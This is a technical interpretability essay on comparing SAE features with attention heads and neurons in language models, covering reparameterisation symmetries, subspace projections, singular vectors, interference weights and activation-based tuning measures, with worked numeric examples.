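An attention head's weights affect its output only through the two products $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$. Each is a $d\times d$ matrix with rank at most $d_{\text{head}}$, so it acts on only a small subspace of the residual stream. McCormick (2025) merges the query and key matrices into $W_{QK}$ and quotes the 2021 framework for transformer circuits, which treats keys, queries and values as intermediate results.

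### Coordinates that mean nothing

If $S$ is any invertible $d_{\text{head}}\times d_{\text{head}}$ matrix, replacing $W_V$ with $SW_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_OS^{-1}$ leaves the product $W_OW_V$ unchanged, as *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) points out, so the head computes the same function. But each row of the new value matrix is a linear combination of the old rows.

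Suppose a head in a three-dimensional stream has value rows $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$. A feature along the first axis has cosines of 1 and 0 with them. If we rotate the head's internal coordinates by 45 degrees, both cosines have magnitude 0.71. A suitable $S$ can turn the first row into any nonzero vector in the plane of the first two axes, so its cosine with the feature can take any value from −1 to 1.

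Neurons don't have this freedom because each neuron applies its nonlinearity to its own coordinate. Between $W_V$ and $W_O$, a head only averages value vectors over tokens, using the same attention weights for every coordinate.

Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes that all the heads in a group must share the same rotation of the value coordinates. The rows are still as arbitrary as before. The heads in a group also read their values from the same part of the stream, so comparing features with the value matrix alone cannot distinguish the heads.

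Queries and keys have the same freedom in GPT-2, but most newer models restrict it through rotary position encoding, or RoPE. RoPE groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. The score becomes

$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top R(j-i)\,W_K\,x_j$$

where $R(j-i)$ is the rotation for the distance between the two tokens. A change of coordinates now has to leave the score alone at every distance. Yao and colleagues show that this allows us to rotate and rescale each pair separately, and nothing else. For a head with 128 dimensions, that leaves 128 free numbers instead of 16,384. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) concludes that this smaller group of changes fully characterises the symmetry of attention with RoPE.

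Under RoPE, a single row of $W_Q$ is still arbitrary because we can rotate it within its pair. This rotation doesn't change the plane that the pair's two rows span, so we can compare features with that plane. This doesn't help with the value matrix. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) explains that the value and output matrices can absorb a rescaling under any position encoding, because they act after the head has computed its attention weights.

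### Projecting a feature onto a subspace

The rows of $W_V$ span a subspace of at most $d_{\text{head}}$ dimensions, and the head can't copy anything perpendicular to it. Changing the internal coordinates changes the rows but not their span. So one valid measure is the share of a feature's length that lies inside this subspace. If the columns of $B$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span it, the measure is

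$$\frac{\lVert B^\top f\rVert}{\lVert f\rVert}$$

which is the cosine of the angle between $f$ and the nearest vector in the subspace. The rows of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ give the subspaces for queries and keys, and the columns of $W_O$ give the subspace the head writes to. As with neurons, we have to fold the normalisation gains into the three reading matrices, and the decoder direction is the one to use when asking what a feature's presence does to the head.

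The chance level is much higher than for a single vector. The squared coordinates of a random unit vector average $1/d$ each, so $d_{\text{head}}$ of them add up to $d_{\text{head}}/d$ on average, and a typical projection is

$$\sqrt{\frac{d_{\text{head}}}{d}}$$

In GPT-2 Small, a random unit vector in the 768-dimensional residual stream typically has a projection of length 0.29 onto the 64-dimensional subspace a head reads from. The standard deviation is about 0.024, so the largest projection among 24,576 random directions (the dictionary size in a public set of SAEs for this model) would be about 0.39. Each layer also has 12 heads, and 12 times 64 is 768. If the heads in a layer read from perpendicular subspaces, the squares of a feature's 12 projections would add up to 1, and every feature would have a projection of at least 0.29 onto one of them. A projection of 0.3 is therefore not evidence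 that a head is aligned with a feature.

The projection also treats all directions in the subspace alike, although the head may copy one of them a hundred times as strongly as another. A measure that takes this into account is

$$\frac{\sqrt d\;\lVert W_{OV}f\rVert}{\lVert W_{OV}\rVert_F\,\lVert f\rVert}$$

where $\lVert W_{OV}\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. Its square averages 1 for random directions, so a value of 3 means that the head copies the feature three times as strongly as a typical direction. Suppose a head in GPT-2 Small copied one direction with strength 10, a perpendicular one with strength 0.1, and nothing else. A feature along the second direction would have a projection of 1 but a score of only 0.28. I would report both numbers, since the first only tells us that the feature's information could get through.

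### Attributing learned features to heads

An earlier method started from the features instead of the weights. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the averaged value vectors of all the heads in a layer, joined end to end. A decoder direction $d_i$ then consists of one slice $d_{i,k}$ for each head $k$, and the share of the feature that belongs to head $k$ is

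$$h_{i,k}=\frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_j\lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}$$

They trained on the vectors before the output matrix because the layer sums the heads' outputs after that step, and you can't tell from the sum which head a feature came from.

For each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small, they inspected the ten features with the largest shares by hand. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so they estimated that about 90% of the heads perform at least two unrelated tasks. This estimate depends on human judgement and on the SAE, so they checked one case without the SAE. The features of head 10.2 (layer 10, head 2) suggested that it copies digits from earlier in the text and also completes web addresses. Removing this head raised the loss on synthetic data for each task more than removing any other head in the layer did.

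The method also helped explain why GPT-2 Small has two induction heads in layer 5. Induction heads continue a repeated sequence, so after "A B … A" they attend to B. The top features of head 5.1 were active where at least two tokens in a row had repeated, which suggested that this head specialises in longer matches. Kissane and colleagues then took real text with such matches and changed one token, so that only a single token still matched. Head 5.1's average attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

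The formula is flawed because its result depends on arbitrary coordinates. Multiplying one head's value matrix by ten and dividing its output matrix by ten leaves the model unchanged but makes the head's part of the SAE's input ten times larger. The matching decoder slices also grow, which raises the head's apparent share of every feature. Measuring $\lVert W_{O,k}\,d_{i,k}\rVert$ instead, where $W_{O,k}$ is head $k$'s own output matrix, fixes this because the two factors cancel, and it still measures each head separately. I don't know how much this would change the rankings in GPT-2 Small, since that depends on how much the scales of its heads differ.

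### Scoring pairs of features

Kissane and colleagues left the query and key matrices for later work. These matrices compare two tokens, so the natural score involves two features:

$$d_i^\top W_{QK}\,d_j\qquad\text{and}\qquad d_i^\top W_{OV}\,d_j$$

The first score is how much the attention score rises when feature $i$ is present at the attending token and feature $j$ at the attended token, each at strength 1. The second score is how much of the head's output lies along the direction of feature $i$ when the head attends to a token with feature $j$. To measure whether the head activates feature $i$, we have to replace $d_i$ in the second score with the encoder direction $e_i$.

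If we write both tokens as sums of features, the full attention score is the sum of such terms over all feature pairs, each multiplied by the strengths of both features, plus terms from the SAE's bias. A pair therefore contributes only when both features are active. Similarly, a feature that only opened the gate of a gated neuron had no effect alone.

For random unit vectors, both scores have a standard deviation of $\lVert W\rVert_F/d$, where $W$ is the matrix in question. But 24,576 features give about 600 million pairs for each head, so the largest score would be six or seven standard deviations above zero by chance, assuming the head is about equally sensitive in all 64 of its dimensions. If one dimension dominated, each score would be a product of two nearly normal numbers, and the largest would be around 17 standard deviations above zero. A baseline should therefore keep the head's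 real matrix and replace the features, preferably with random vectors that share their covariance.

Liu and Deng used the first score to describe the SAE features of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They passed the decoder direction of each feature in one layer through the next layer's normalisation, then through the query and key matrices of each of that layer's heads. The score for a pair of features $(i, j)$ is the dot product of the query for $i$ and the key for $j$, divided by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$. To see which features would receive the most attention, they applied a softmax to each feature's scores against the entire dictionary, as if every feature were a separate token.

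A feature is a query specialist if, in at least one head, more than 95% of its simulated attention goes to ten keys. A feature is a key hub if, in at least one head, it receives an average of more than 25% of the attention of the ten queries that attend to it most. On average, 40% of features were query specialists in Gemma 2 2B, 54% in Gemma 2 9B and 10% in Llama 3.1 8B. Key hubs were much rarer, at 2.9%, 6.2% and 0.9% respectively.

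I wouldn't take these percentages as estimates of what happens in real text. Normalisation scales each decoder direction to the length of a typical whole stream vector, but in a real token, many features share that length. If a feature supplies a tenth of the length at both tokens, its real contribution to the score is a hundredth of the simulated one. That would reduce a lead of 10 in the score, which gives one key about 22,000 times the attention of another, to a lead of 0.1, which gives it only 1.1 times as much. Liu and Deng found that dropping the normalisation left the ranking of features nearly unchanged, with average rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.99. But a softmax depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order, so this check doesn't support the thresholds. The scores also leave out RoPE, which both model families use, so strictly they apply only at a distance of zero.

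The pattern across layers has a similar problem. In the Gemma models, the average score was negative in early and late layers and strongly positive in the middle. In Llama 3.1 8B it was negative almost everywhere, though its magnitude also peaked in the middle. Liu and Deng point out that Llama's negative scores aren't a contradiction, because adding the same number to all of a query's scores doesn't change the softmax. But this applies to Gemma too, because the two averaged each query's scores over all the keys, and the softmax cancels that average.

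The counts of specialists are better evidence because they are taken after the softmax. In both Gemma models the counts rose and fell with a period of two layers, which matches Gemma 2's alternation between layers that attend only to nearby tokens and layers that attend to the whole text. Llama's layers don't alternate, and its counts showed no oscillation. So the scores do reflect the architecture.

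Liu and Deng also compared these roles with the token-related features described earlier. In most layers of the Gemma models, features whose decoders promoted a group of related tokens had lower attention scores than other features, although the two groups overlapped a lot. Llama's later layers followed the same pattern. The pattern was reversed in its first 11 layers, where features that recognised particular input tokens could have higher scores than the rest.

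To test the scores, they removed features and measured how the attention changed. For each query specialist, they took the text that activated it most, removed the specialist, and computed the KL divergence (a measure of how much a probability distribution has changed) for the attention of the head in which it had scored highest. They matched the comparison feature as in their token experiment, but required that it not be a specialist in any head. Across 18 sets of trials, the median divergence was 0.010 to 0.246 for specialists and at most 0.0017 for comparison features. The specialist had the larger effect in at least 93% of pairs in every set, typically by a factor of about 100. Removing a key hub changed the average attention it received from later tokens by only 0.0001 to 0.003, but this was 9 to 37 times the effect of removing the comparison feature.

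However, the comparison is less even than it looks. Removing a feature subtracts its decoder vector multiplied by its activation, but Liu and Deng matched only the lengths of the vectors. The specialist was at its peak activation, while its partner only had to be active. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so a specialist ten times as active as its partner would have about a hundred times the effect even if its scores were ordinary. The token experiment has the same weakness, though its measure grows only in proportion to the change. I doubt that differences in activation explain the whole result, but a fair estimate of the ratio would require matching them.

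They suggest that Llama has fewer specialists partly because its SAE has twice as many features, so one role may be split between several features with weaker scores. In their derivation, the split features point in the same direction and differ only in length. Normalising each decoder direction removes differences in length, so this kind of splitting couldn't lower the measured scores, though splitting a role between features that point in different directions still could.

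### Singular vectors

Scoring 600 million pairs for each head is a lot of work, and we may not trust the dictionary. The singular value decomposition finds special directions in the head's matrix itself:

$$W_{QK}=\sum_{k=1}^{d_{\text{head}}}\sigma_k\,u_kv_k^\top,\qquad x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j=\sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_i\cdot u_k)(v_k\cdot x_j)$$

The left singular vectors $u_k$ are orthonormal, as are the right singular vectors $v_k$. The singular values $\sigma_k$ are non-negative and, by convention, ordered from largest to smallest. A head's attention score is thus a sum of up to $d_{\text{head}}$ terms. Each term multiplies the attending token's component along one direction by the attended token's component along another, and weights the product by $\sigma_k$. For $W_{OV}$, the head reads from the right singular directions and writes to the left ones.

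The singular value decomposition uses only the product matrix, so it doesn't depend on the head's internal coordinates. The singular vectors are directions in the residual stream, so we can compute their cosines with features in the usual way. Flipping the signs of $u_k$ and $v_k$ together doesn't change the matrix, so the sign of a cosine with one vector is meaningful only alongside the sign of the corresponding cosine with the other.

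When two singular values are equal, though, the singular vectors are again arbitrary. Suppose a head tests for two feature pairs with the same strength, and all the features are perpendicular. We can then rotate $u_1$ and $u_2$ in their plane, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ in theirs by the same angle, without changing the head's matrix. The software may return the features themselves or vectors halfway between them, with cosines of 0.71.

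Nearly equal singular values are almost as bad as equal ones. If the strengths are 3 and 2.9, and the head also responds to the two mismatched pairs with a strength of 0.05, the singular vectors turn by 22.5 degrees and their cosines with the features fall to 0.92. With strengths of 3 and 2, the same mismatched responses turn them by only about 3 degrees. Reported cosines with singular vectors should therefore include the singular values. Where several values are close together, one should project the feature onto the subspace their vectors span, for which the chance level is $\sqrt{k/d}$ with $k$ vectors. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also looks for subspaces instead of single directions when it splits the attention score by feature.

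A large gap between the first two singular values doesn't guarantee that the first singular vector matches a single feature. Suppose a head responds equally to two query-key feature pairs, and the two query features have a cosine of 0.6 with each other, as do the two key features. The singular values are then 1.6 and 0.4 times the strength of one pair. Despite this large gap, the first query-side singular vector, $u_1$, points along the average of the two query features and has a cosine of 0.89 with each. Singular vectors have to be perpendicular, and features in superposition usually aren't, so it is surprising that several earlier studies found singular vectors that seemed to match individual features.

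### Why singular vectors might match features

To find out when this happens, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, added an attention head to the small networks used to study superposition. In the basic version, the network had to represent 20 features in ten dimensions and reconstruct them, while the head had to attend from one token to another whenever chosen features were present in the two tokens. The network learned the feature directions and the head's weights together, and both could be inspected.

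Without the head, the features formed ten pairs of opposite directions, spread evenly over the space. When the head had to detect a single pair of query and key features, its matrix developed one large singular value, with $u_1$ along the query feature and $v_1$ along the key feature. The other 18 features moved into the space perpendicular to those two. In a larger version, with 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 query-key pairs to detect, all 40 features in those pairs aligned with singular vectors, and the singular values followed the importance of the pairs.

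During training, the pairs aligned one after another. In a run with four pairs, the first left singular vector moved into alignment at around step 1,500, while its feature hardly changed. The second had moved by about step 4,000, and then its feature abruptly became perpendicular to the first. Alignment persisted across different numbers of features, head sizes and weights on the attention task. It failed only when each feature appeared in less than about 4% of tokens, which made pairs too rare for the network to learn.

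Two choices in the set-up favour alignment. In every experiment with several pairs, the pairs have different target strengths, which keeps the singular values apart and avoids the ambiguity described above. The network is also trained to reconstruct the features, which directly pushes them to be perpendicular. Franco and colleagues prove, for two pairs, that a penalty on overlap makes features perpendicular as long as it doesn't reduce the head's accuracy. Language models aren't trained to reconstruct their own features, so any such pressure would have to come indirectly from predicting text.

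Their main theorem concerns a single pair $(x_1,y_1)$ with fixed feature directions. If the columns of $X$ are all the query features and the columns of $Y$ all the key features, the head that training produces has

$$u_1\propto(XX^\top)^{-1}x_1,\qquad v_1\propto(YY^\top)^{-1}y_1$$

The proof assumes a target attention pattern generated by a head of exactly this form, and shows that training recovers it and nothing else. The target is the least-squares solution to the requirement that the head respond to this pair and no other, so the choice isn't arbitrary. But the theorem can't show that real heads have such targets.

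For the two overlapping features $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$ from the discussion of encoders and decoders, the formula gives $u_1\propto(1,-0.75)$ for the first. This is the ideal encoder direction, and its cosine with the feature is 0.8. The singular vectors are therefore filters in the sense of Haufe and colleagues, and multiplying $u_1$ by $XX^\top$ recovers the feature. I expect singular vectors of $W_{QK}$ to match encoder directions better than decoder directions, although Franco and colleagues didn't test this. When the features are spread evenly, the encoder and decoder directions coincide, and the singular vectors match both exactly.

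A second theorem bounds the angle between singular vector and feature in terms of the largest relative deviation of $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$ from an even spread. If both have the same deviation, the bound is uninformative once that deviation exceeds about 0.11. Franco and colleagues measured deviations of 10 to 55 for public SAEs of GPT-2 Small, so the theorem is no help for real models. They acknowledge that the bound can be very loose.

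The researchers froze the features of the small network, stretched them along one random direction to reach deviations like those in GPT-2, and trained only the head. The average cosine between a feature and its best singular vector stayed above 0.75 even near the top of the range of deviations, and converting the singular vectors back with $XX^\top$ improved it. The 0.75 is less impressive given that, in ten dimensions, a random direction has a cosine of about 0.6 with the nearest of ten perpendicular vectors.

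Another experiment used a head with RoPE. Three feature pairs had fixed targets, and the target of a fourth varied with the distance between the tokens. All four pairs aligned with the singular vectors of $W_{QK}$ at distance zero. After training, the fixed pairs were in the slowly rotating planes, where distance matters least, and the fourth was in the plane whose rotation speed matched its target.

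Real heads handle many more features than they have dimensions. When Franco and colleagues gave a five-dimensional head up to ten pairs, the most important pairs each kept their own singular vector, and the least important ones all shared the last. The head could not distinguish the pairs that shared a vector, so it could respond to the query feature of one with the key feature of another. A real head has 64 dimensions and thousands of possible features, so a large part of it might be shared in this way.

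### Testing the idea in language models

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Franco and colleagues tested indirectly whether singular vectors match them. If singular vectors do match features, and only a few relevant features are present, a few of the $d_{\text{head}}$ terms in the attention score should account for most of it. The researchers call this sparse attention decomposition. Because softmax depends only on differences between scores, they decomposed the attended token's score minus the average score of the other tokens.

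They used Pythia-160M, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training, and gave it a short text about two restaurant workers, Simon and Andrew. The text stops just before naming the person to whom Simon gives a basketball, and the model should continue with "Andrew". Earlier research had identified 12 heads involved in this task. To measure sparsity, they divided the square of the terms' average absolute value by the average of their squares. This gives 1 when all the terms are equally large and $1/n$ when only one of $n$ terms is nonzero. The measure fell during training, much as it did in the small network.

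The sparsity depends on the particular directions of the singular vectors, not just on trained heads having a few very large singular values. As a control, they randomly rotated the sets of left and right singular vectors while keeping the singular values, and the fall disappeared. The largest terms also often belonged to some of the smallest singular values.

The control does not rule out that some singular vectors merely align with the dominant directions of the residual stream, a possibility Franco and colleagues mention. A term with a small singular value can be large only if the tokens have large components along $u_k$ and $v_k$. Tokens would have large components along the dominant directions whether or not those directions represented anything in particular, and a random rotation would move the singular vectors away from them. A stricter control would use rotations that preserve the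 singular vectors' overlap with the dominant directions.

They also counted how many terms it takes to reach the full score, and typically needed one to four in Pythia. In GPT-2 the number was small for most heads over 128 prompts. This count can mislead because the terms have signs. If the terms are 4, 3, −3 and −3, the total is 1 and the first term alone exceeds it, although all four are large. The sparsity measure avoids this problem because it uses only the sizes of the terms. It gives 0.98 for this example.

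Some of the 12 heads in Pythia became much less sparse than others, and Franco and colleagues suggest that those heads may involve more features. Close singular values could produce the same result, because they would spread a single feature pair over several terms. Rotating the singular vectors within each group of similar values could distinguish the two explanations. If some rotation made the terms sparse, the head would involve only a few features.

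Even where the terms are sparse, a head can have more than one meaning. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) describes singular vectors with the automatic methods used for SAE features. In one head, some singular vectors concerned Halloween and others located positions in the text. Naming the whole head after the Halloween vectors would have left out the others.

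## When alignment does and does not show tuning

Naming a unit after its best-aligned feature assumes that this feature is what usually activates the unit. Whether that's true depends on the unit's other inputs at the same time, all of which a sparse code lets us list.

### Everything a neuron receives

The earlier formula for a neuron's response to a sum of features needs one more term when the features come from an SAE, for the reconstruction error $\varepsilon$. If feature $j$ has strength $z_j$ and a decoder direction $d_j$ of length 1, an ungated neuron with input weights $w$ and bias $b$ receives

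$$h=\sum_j z_j\,(w\cdot d_j)+w\cdot\varepsilon+b$$

(We can count the SAE's constant term as part of the neuron's bias.)

If $w$ also has length 1, its cosine with feature $j$ is $w\cdot d_j$, which is one factor in one term of this sum.

A neuron can have a low cosine with every feature in a dictionary and still respond to something quite specific, if it reads mostly from directions that the dictionary reconstructs badly. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) trained cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to the MLP outputs of their own layer and all later ones. The largest dictionaries left a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% on an 18-layer model and 21.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. These figures are averages over all directions, so the error in the directions a particular neuron reads from may be higher.

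To find out when the best-aligned feature is also the one the neuron is tuned to, we can take the neuron's average input on tokens where feature $j$ is active and subtract the average on tokens where it isn't:

$$\Delta_j=m_j\,(w\cdot d_j)+\sum_{k\neq j}(w\cdot d_k)\big(E[z_k\mid z_j>0]-E[z_k\mid z_j=0]\big)+\Delta_j^{\varepsilon}$$

Here $m_j$ is the feature's average strength when it is active, and $\Delta_j^{\varepsilon}$ is the same difference for the error term. The middle sum comes from features that occur with feature $j$ more or less often than chance. It vanishes if features occur independently, and the last term vanishes if the error is unrelated to feature $j$. If both vanish, only the cosine times $m_j$ remains. So the best-aligned feature raises the neuron's input most if features occur independently, the error is unrelated to them, and they are all about equally strong when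 active.

Even then, "tuned to feature $j$" could mean that the neuron fires when the feature is present, or that the feature is present when the neuron fires. The second depends on how common the feature is:

$$P(j\mid\text{fires})=\frac{P(\text{fires}\mid j)\,P(j)}{P(\text{fires})}$$

The best-aligned feature causes most of a neuron's firings only if it pushes the neuron over its threshold and other features, alone or in the combinations found in real text, rarely do so without it. A well-placed bias can meet these conditions even when the cosine similarity between the feature and the neuron's weights is modest.

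A very high cosine gives some protection against other features. If a neuron has a cosine of $c$ with feature $j$, a feature perpendicular to $j$ can have a cosine of at most $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ with the neuron. It therefore contributes less than feature $j$ unless it is at least $c/\sqrt{1-c^2}$ times as strong. That ratio is 1.0 at a cosine of 0.7, 2.1 at 0.9, 3.0 at 0.95 and 7.0 at 0.99. So with a cosine of 0.9, a perpendicular feature three times as strong can still outweigh the one the neuron seems to match. (Features that overlap with $j$ can reach the neuron even at a cosine of 1, as in the two-feature example.)

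### A rare aligned feature and a common weak one

Suppose a neuron's input weights have length 1 and cosine similarities of 0.4 with feature A and 0.1 with feature B. Feature A is active on 0.1% of tokens at strength 5, and feature B is active on 20% of tokens at strength 25. The neuron fires when its weighted input exceeds 1.8, and it receives no other input.

Feature A contributes $0.4\times5=2.0$ and feature B contributes $0.1\times25=2.5$, so either is enough to make the neuron fire. If the two features occur independently, the neuron fires on $1-0.999\times0.8=20.08\%$ of tokens. Feature A is present in about 0.5% of these firings ($0.1/20.08$) and feature B in 99.6%. Anyone who read a sample of the neuron's activations would call it a B neuron, although its cosine with A is four times as large.

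The cosine correctly identified a feature that activates the neuron, since the neuron fires every time A is present. But A almost never accounts for the neuron's activity.

Changing the bias changes the neuron's tuning, but neither cosine changes. With a threshold of 2.2, A alone can no longer activate the neuron, and its share of the firings drops to 0.1%, the same as its share of all tokens. With a threshold of 3, the neuron fires only when A and B are both present, so A is present in every firing. This happens on 0.02% of tokens.

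A neuron can also align with a feature without being tuned to it if the feature is always active. Suppose a feature is active on every token at strength 10 and has a cosine of 0.5 with the neuron. It adds 5 to the neuron's input on every token, which has the same effect as a larger bias. The neuron's activity therefore carries no information about the feature, even though the cosine is higher than A's.

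### Many weak features at once

Conversely, a neuron can be sharply tuned without aligning well with any feature. Suppose twenty features concern legal text, each with a cosine of 0.08 with the neuron and a strength of 5 when active. Each contributes 0.4, so with the same threshold of 1.8, the neuron fires when five are active. In 2,560 dimensions, a cosine of 0.08 is below the best match expected by chance from a dictionary of 262,144 features, so none of the twenty would stand out.

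Suppose a neuron fires when at least five of twenty features are active, and each feature is active on 2% of tokens. If the features occurred independently, the neuron would fire on about one token in 26,000. Now suppose that 4% of tokens are in legal text, and that each feature is active on half of those, independently of the others, and nowhere else. Each feature is as common as before, but the neuron now fires on 99.4% of legal tokens, or about one token in 25 overall. This makes it an excellent detector of legal text, which can't be inferred from its cosines with the twenty features because they don't measure how often the features occur together.

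A neuron's best match also depends on the dictionary. A coarser dictionary might have a single feature for legal text, pointing along the sum of the twenty directions. If those directions are perpendicular to each other, this feature has a cosine of $0.08\times\sqrt{20}\approx0.36$ with the neuron, so the neuron's best match is 0.36 instead of 0.08. The choice of dictionary changes how the total input $w\cdot x$ is divided into features, but not the total itself.

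### Interference weights

The features in these examples all appear in real text and affect the neuron when they do. A large weight can also connect two features that never occur together, in which case it doesn't affect how the network processes ordinary text.

The weight between an earlier feature $i$ and a later feature $j$ is the dot product $d_i\cdot e_j$ of $i$'s decoder direction and $j$'s encoder direction. Researchers call it a virtual weight because the model doesn't store it. A neuron's $w\cdot d_i$ is the same kind of quantity, with the neuron's input weights $w$ in place of $e_j$. Olah and colleagues argue that if the features in two layers are in superposition, the weights between them must be as well. Some virtual weights, called interference weights, are then by-products of fitting many features into few dimensions. We can define them by how far a weight departs from the value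 it would have without superposition, or by how much the loss changes when we remove the weight.

Olah and colleagues demonstrated this in small networks, though they ask readers to treat the results as an informal report. In the simplest version, a network had to reproduce 100 features, each present 2% of the time, through 20 dimensions. Ideally, each feature would connect only to itself. They trained two copies from different random starting points and compared the weights. The weights that mattered for the loss were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other.

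Size alone can't always distinguish useful weights from interference weights. In a harder version, the network had to imitate a random sparse matrix of connections between 128 features through only 16 dimensions, and the two kinds of weights overlapped heavily in size. Another version had two groups of 100 features, and features from different groups never occurred together. The weights between the groups varied more than those within a group, and some were very large and negative. This is expected, because nothing in training pushes two features apart if no input contains both. So some of the largest weights may connect features that never occur together.

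Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for the same thing in a one-layer transformer trained on English text and code. They rewrote the model as 331 million virtual weights between input tokens, positions, transcoder features and output tokens. In capitalised text, the model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after the token "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to an output token raises the probability of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so whenever that weight changes a prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

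They scored weights in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much the model's output probabilities would change without the weight, and helpfulness is how much the loss would rise. For a weight $v$ leading to output token $j$, the effectiveness is

$$\tfrac12\,v^2\,E\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big]$$

where $s$ is the activation of the source and $p_j$ the probability that the model gives to token $j$. If the model considers the token nearly impossible whenever the source is active, $p_j(1-p_j)$ is close to zero and even a large weight scores low. The weight from "IN" to "utions" scored about a thousand times lower than the most effective weights from "IN".

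Some large weights were useful. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights favoured the Chinese full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and they lowered the loss. Across the whole model, however, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only 0.01, from about 3.38, while removing the smallest weights instead raised it far more. The loss was still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have removed some of the harmful weights. Still, the results are direct evidence from a trained language model that a large weight doesn't have to reflect anything useful.

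### Reweighting by co-activation

If the trouble comes from features that rarely occur together, an obvious remedy is to multiply each weight by a measure of how often they do. Ameisen and colleagues give two versions. With $a_i$ as the activation of the source, $a_j$ that of the target and $V_{ij}$ the virtual weight between them,

$$V^{\text{ERA}}_{ij}=E\big[\mathbf 1(a_j>0)\,a_i\big]\,V_{ij},\qquad V^{\text{TWERA}}_{ij}=\frac{E[a_i\,a_j]}{E[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

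Expected residual attribution (ERA) is the source's average contribution to the target over tokens where the target is active. The target-weighted version (TWERA) gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active, because weak activations are often harder to interpret.

Ameisen and colleagues examined a feature of the 18-layer model that promotes the names of games. Many of its largest virtual weights led to features with no clear connection to games. Sorting by TWERA moved these down the list and kept the sensible ones, including a feature for ultimate frisbee.

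If we treat the neuron in the A and B example as the target, ERA gives A a score of 0.002 and B a score of 0.5. TWERA gives 0.01 and 2.5 when we measure the neuron's activation as the excess over its threshold. Both formulas score B about 250 times higher than A, which corrects the misleading ranking by cosine. Multiplying the cosine by the feature's typical strength needs only one number per feature from the data, but it puts B ahead by just 2.5 to 2.0 because it ignores frequency.

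The correction also introduces errors. Suppose another feature has a cosine of 0.01 with the neuron but is active at strength 25 whenever B is. It adds only 0.25 to the neuron's input, while A can make the neuron fire by itself. Yet the feature's TWERA is 0.25, more than twenty times that of A. Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small virtual weights had high TWERA scores, so the ranking depended heavily on the co-activation statistics.

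Both scores also miss inhibition. If a feature has a large negative weight and always turns the neuron off, the two are never active together, and the score is zero. Yet inhibition may be what makes a unit selective. Turner and colleagues describe a transcoder feature that is strongly active only on newlines in code, mostly in repeated declarations. The direct weight from the newline token to this feature is small, and the feature's strongest negative weights come from other whitespace tokens. Through attention, the feature receives similar amounts of input at newlines and at other whitespace tokens, and this input indicates that the text is code. The negative weights cancel it at the other whitespace tokens, leaving the feature active on newlines.

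The largest positive weights, which came from the token's position, were misleading here too. They made the feature look as if it responded to certain places in a document, but position also reached the feature through attention with nearly the opposite effect, so the two inputs added up to roughly a constant.

To capture inhibition, Turner and colleagues recompute the target's activation with the weight removed, so a weight that keeps the target from activating counts as having a large effect. This requires a separate calculation for every token on which the source is active, instead of multiplying the weight by a reusable average. Measuring helpfulness takes even more computation. A single weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so they average over a billion tokens to estimate helpfulness for a sample of weights.

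Each of these corrections makes the measurement less independent of the input. Dunefsky and colleagues split the contribution of one transcoder feature to another into the source's activation, which changes from token to token, and the virtual weight, which doesn't. Reweighting brings the activations back in as an average over a dataset. If we move the A and B neuron to texts in which A is active on 20% of tokens and B on 0.1%, the ERA scores become 0.4 for A and 0.0025 for B, so the ranking reverses although no weight has changed. A reweighted score therefore depends on both the model and the texts used to compute it.

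Another option is to leave the weights unchanged and restrict the features. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model 10,000 two-digit addition problems and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense, with features for particular numbers connecting to features for their sums. The data determine which pairs to examine but don't change their scores. These results apply only to addition, though, and the same features may have other connections in other contexts.

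### Measuring tuning from activations

We can test a claim about tuning by running the model and measuring the tuning directly. Different measures can give considerably different results, as they do for the A and B neuron.

| Measure | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the neuron | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Share of the feature's tokens on which the neuron fires | 100% | 100% |
| Share of the neuron's firings in which the feature is present | 0.5% | 99.6% |
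| Correlation between feature strength and neuron input | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| AUC for detecting the feature from the neuron | 0.84 | 1.00 |

A high correlation supports the claim that the neuron's input and the feature's strength rise and fall together on a given set of texts, but it doesn't show that the feature drives the neuron. In the legal example, suppose another feature is perpendicular to the neuron's weights and active on half of all legal tokens. The neuron fires on 99.4% of the tokens with this feature, although the feature contributes nothing to its input. The cosine of zero describes the mechanism better than the correlation does, though the correlation is a better measure of tuning.

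AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the neuron is more active on a random token with the feature than on a random token without it. A value of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect separation, and a high value supports the claim that the neuron's activation distinguishes the two kinds of token. Because AUC compares one token of each kind, it does not depend on how common the feature is. Feature A therefore has a fairly high AUC of 0.84 even though it is absent from 99.5% of the neuron's firings. For a rare feature, the share of firings in which it is present should accompany the AUC.

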